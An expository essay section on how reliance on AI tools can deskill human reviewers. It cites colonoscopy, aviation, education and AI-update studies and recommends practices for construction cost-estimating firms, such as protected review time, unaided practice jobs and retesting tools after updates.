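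*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

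| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

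The comparison was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The last row of the table shows that doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had found them without it a few months earlier. That gap could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with a change in patients or workload that affected every examination.

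Even if the tool did cause the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the software to mark something. A firm would want to know which, since people can probably recover a habit of searching faster than a lost skill. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help show which explanation is right.

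Airline pilots show that some parts of a skill last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

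If estimating is similar, a surveyor who has used a takeoff tool for five years will still know how to measure a wall, but she may be slower to notice that a price leaves out temporary works or that a drawing doesn't match the specification. No experiment has shown this for surveyors, and searching live video is a very different task from checking quantities over several days.

Estimating also carries a risk that colonoscopy doesn't. A surveyor often judges a price by what similar buildings cost, which she learns from her own past work. If the tool drafted all her recent estimates, her idea of a normal price will come partly from the tool, and she will be less likely to notice an error it makes on every job.

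### How juniors learn to review work they have never done

Junior surveyors have traditionally learned by measuring drawings, but a takeoff tool now does that work first. A junior who starts by reviewing the tool's quantities may never learn how easy it is to count a wall twice or measure to the wrong edge. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were right only about a fifth of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so inexperienced reviewers may catch few of the tool's errors in their early years.

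Good results with the tool don't show that a junior is learning. The junior oncologists who edited AI chest contours, for example, did about as well as if they had changed nothing.

An experiment in schools suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how learners use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students with a second version, which gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of answers, scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

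Trainee surveyors are adults with more at stake and several years to learn, so the figures won't apply to them. A firm could still use the idea by having a junior measure one floor by hand before she sees the tool's quantities, then explain every difference to a senior colleague. Some differences will be her mistakes and some the tool's, and she needs to learn to recognise both. The firm should also test her occasionally without the tool, because her reviewed estimates can't show what she would have noticed alone.

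### What a firm can do

The firm can **protect review time** by working out how long a proper review takes and setting the number of jobs from that, rather than leaving reviewers whatever time remains. In the earlier example, this means two and a half estimates a week instead of five. Pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under a countdown, which indirectly supports this approach, but no experiment here tests protected time itself. It is also expensive, because the firm gives up half its potential output. A firm that can't afford this could cut the checking time with source links or decide openly which lines it will leave unchecked.

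**Accepting and rejecting should take similar effort.** For the most expensive lines, the tool could ask the surveyor which drawing she checked the quantity against, whether or not she changes it. Asking this for all 400 lines would take hours, and she would probably give the same answer each time. The greenhouse gas experiment did not test adding work to acceptance, so a firm should try this on copies of past estimates first. The firm should not judge reviewers by how often they agree with the tool. It should not reward disagreement either, since that would encourage needless edits.

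**Firms should schedule some work without the tool so that surveyors stay in practice.** If a surveyor prices every twentieth job by hand, she spends 40 hours on it instead of 16, which adds 7.5% to the time for all 20 jobs. The firm also gets an independent price to compare with the tool's. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow, to maintain their skills. That advice does not prove that a particular amount of practice works. Nobody knows whether one job in 20 is enough for a surveyor, so the firm should test her unaided work from time to time and adjust the schedule.

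**Reviewers should have the authority to stop a job.** A surveyor who finds a serious problem an hour before the deadline needs to be able to hold the bid without first persuading the manager who wants to win it. The evidence for this is weak. The survey of radiotherapy clinics linked open discussion of errors with more checking, but the openness may not have caused it. The allegations against naviHealth show how a firm could undermine such authority. The company said its coordinators were free to approve a longer stay, but that freedom would mean little if managers disciplined those who used it. A firm should therefore record each time someone stops a job and have a person outside the project review how the manager responded.

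**A tool should be retested with its reviewers after each update.** Reviewers gradually learn where a tool goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate version of an AI system can make the person and the system perform worse together if it fails in cases where the person had learned to trust it. The participants did a simple online task, but an estimator could easily make the same mistake of trusting an updated tool where it now fails.

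A new version of an estimating tool can make fewer errors overall but introduce some that reviewers have had no chance to learn about. Suppose a firm keeps ten past estimates with 4,000 lines whose correct quantities it knows. The old version gets 200 lines wrong and the new version gets 120 wrong, but the old version got 40 of those 120 right. The firm can find these new errors by running both versions on the same drawings and comparing the results, which takes little of the reviewers' time. It should then tell reviewers what has changed and include the new kinds of error in a short seeded test.

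This works only if the firm knows when the tool changes. The firm's contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, and each estimate should record the version that produced it. If the supplier won't delay an update for testing, reviewers should check more lines than usual until the firm has tested it.
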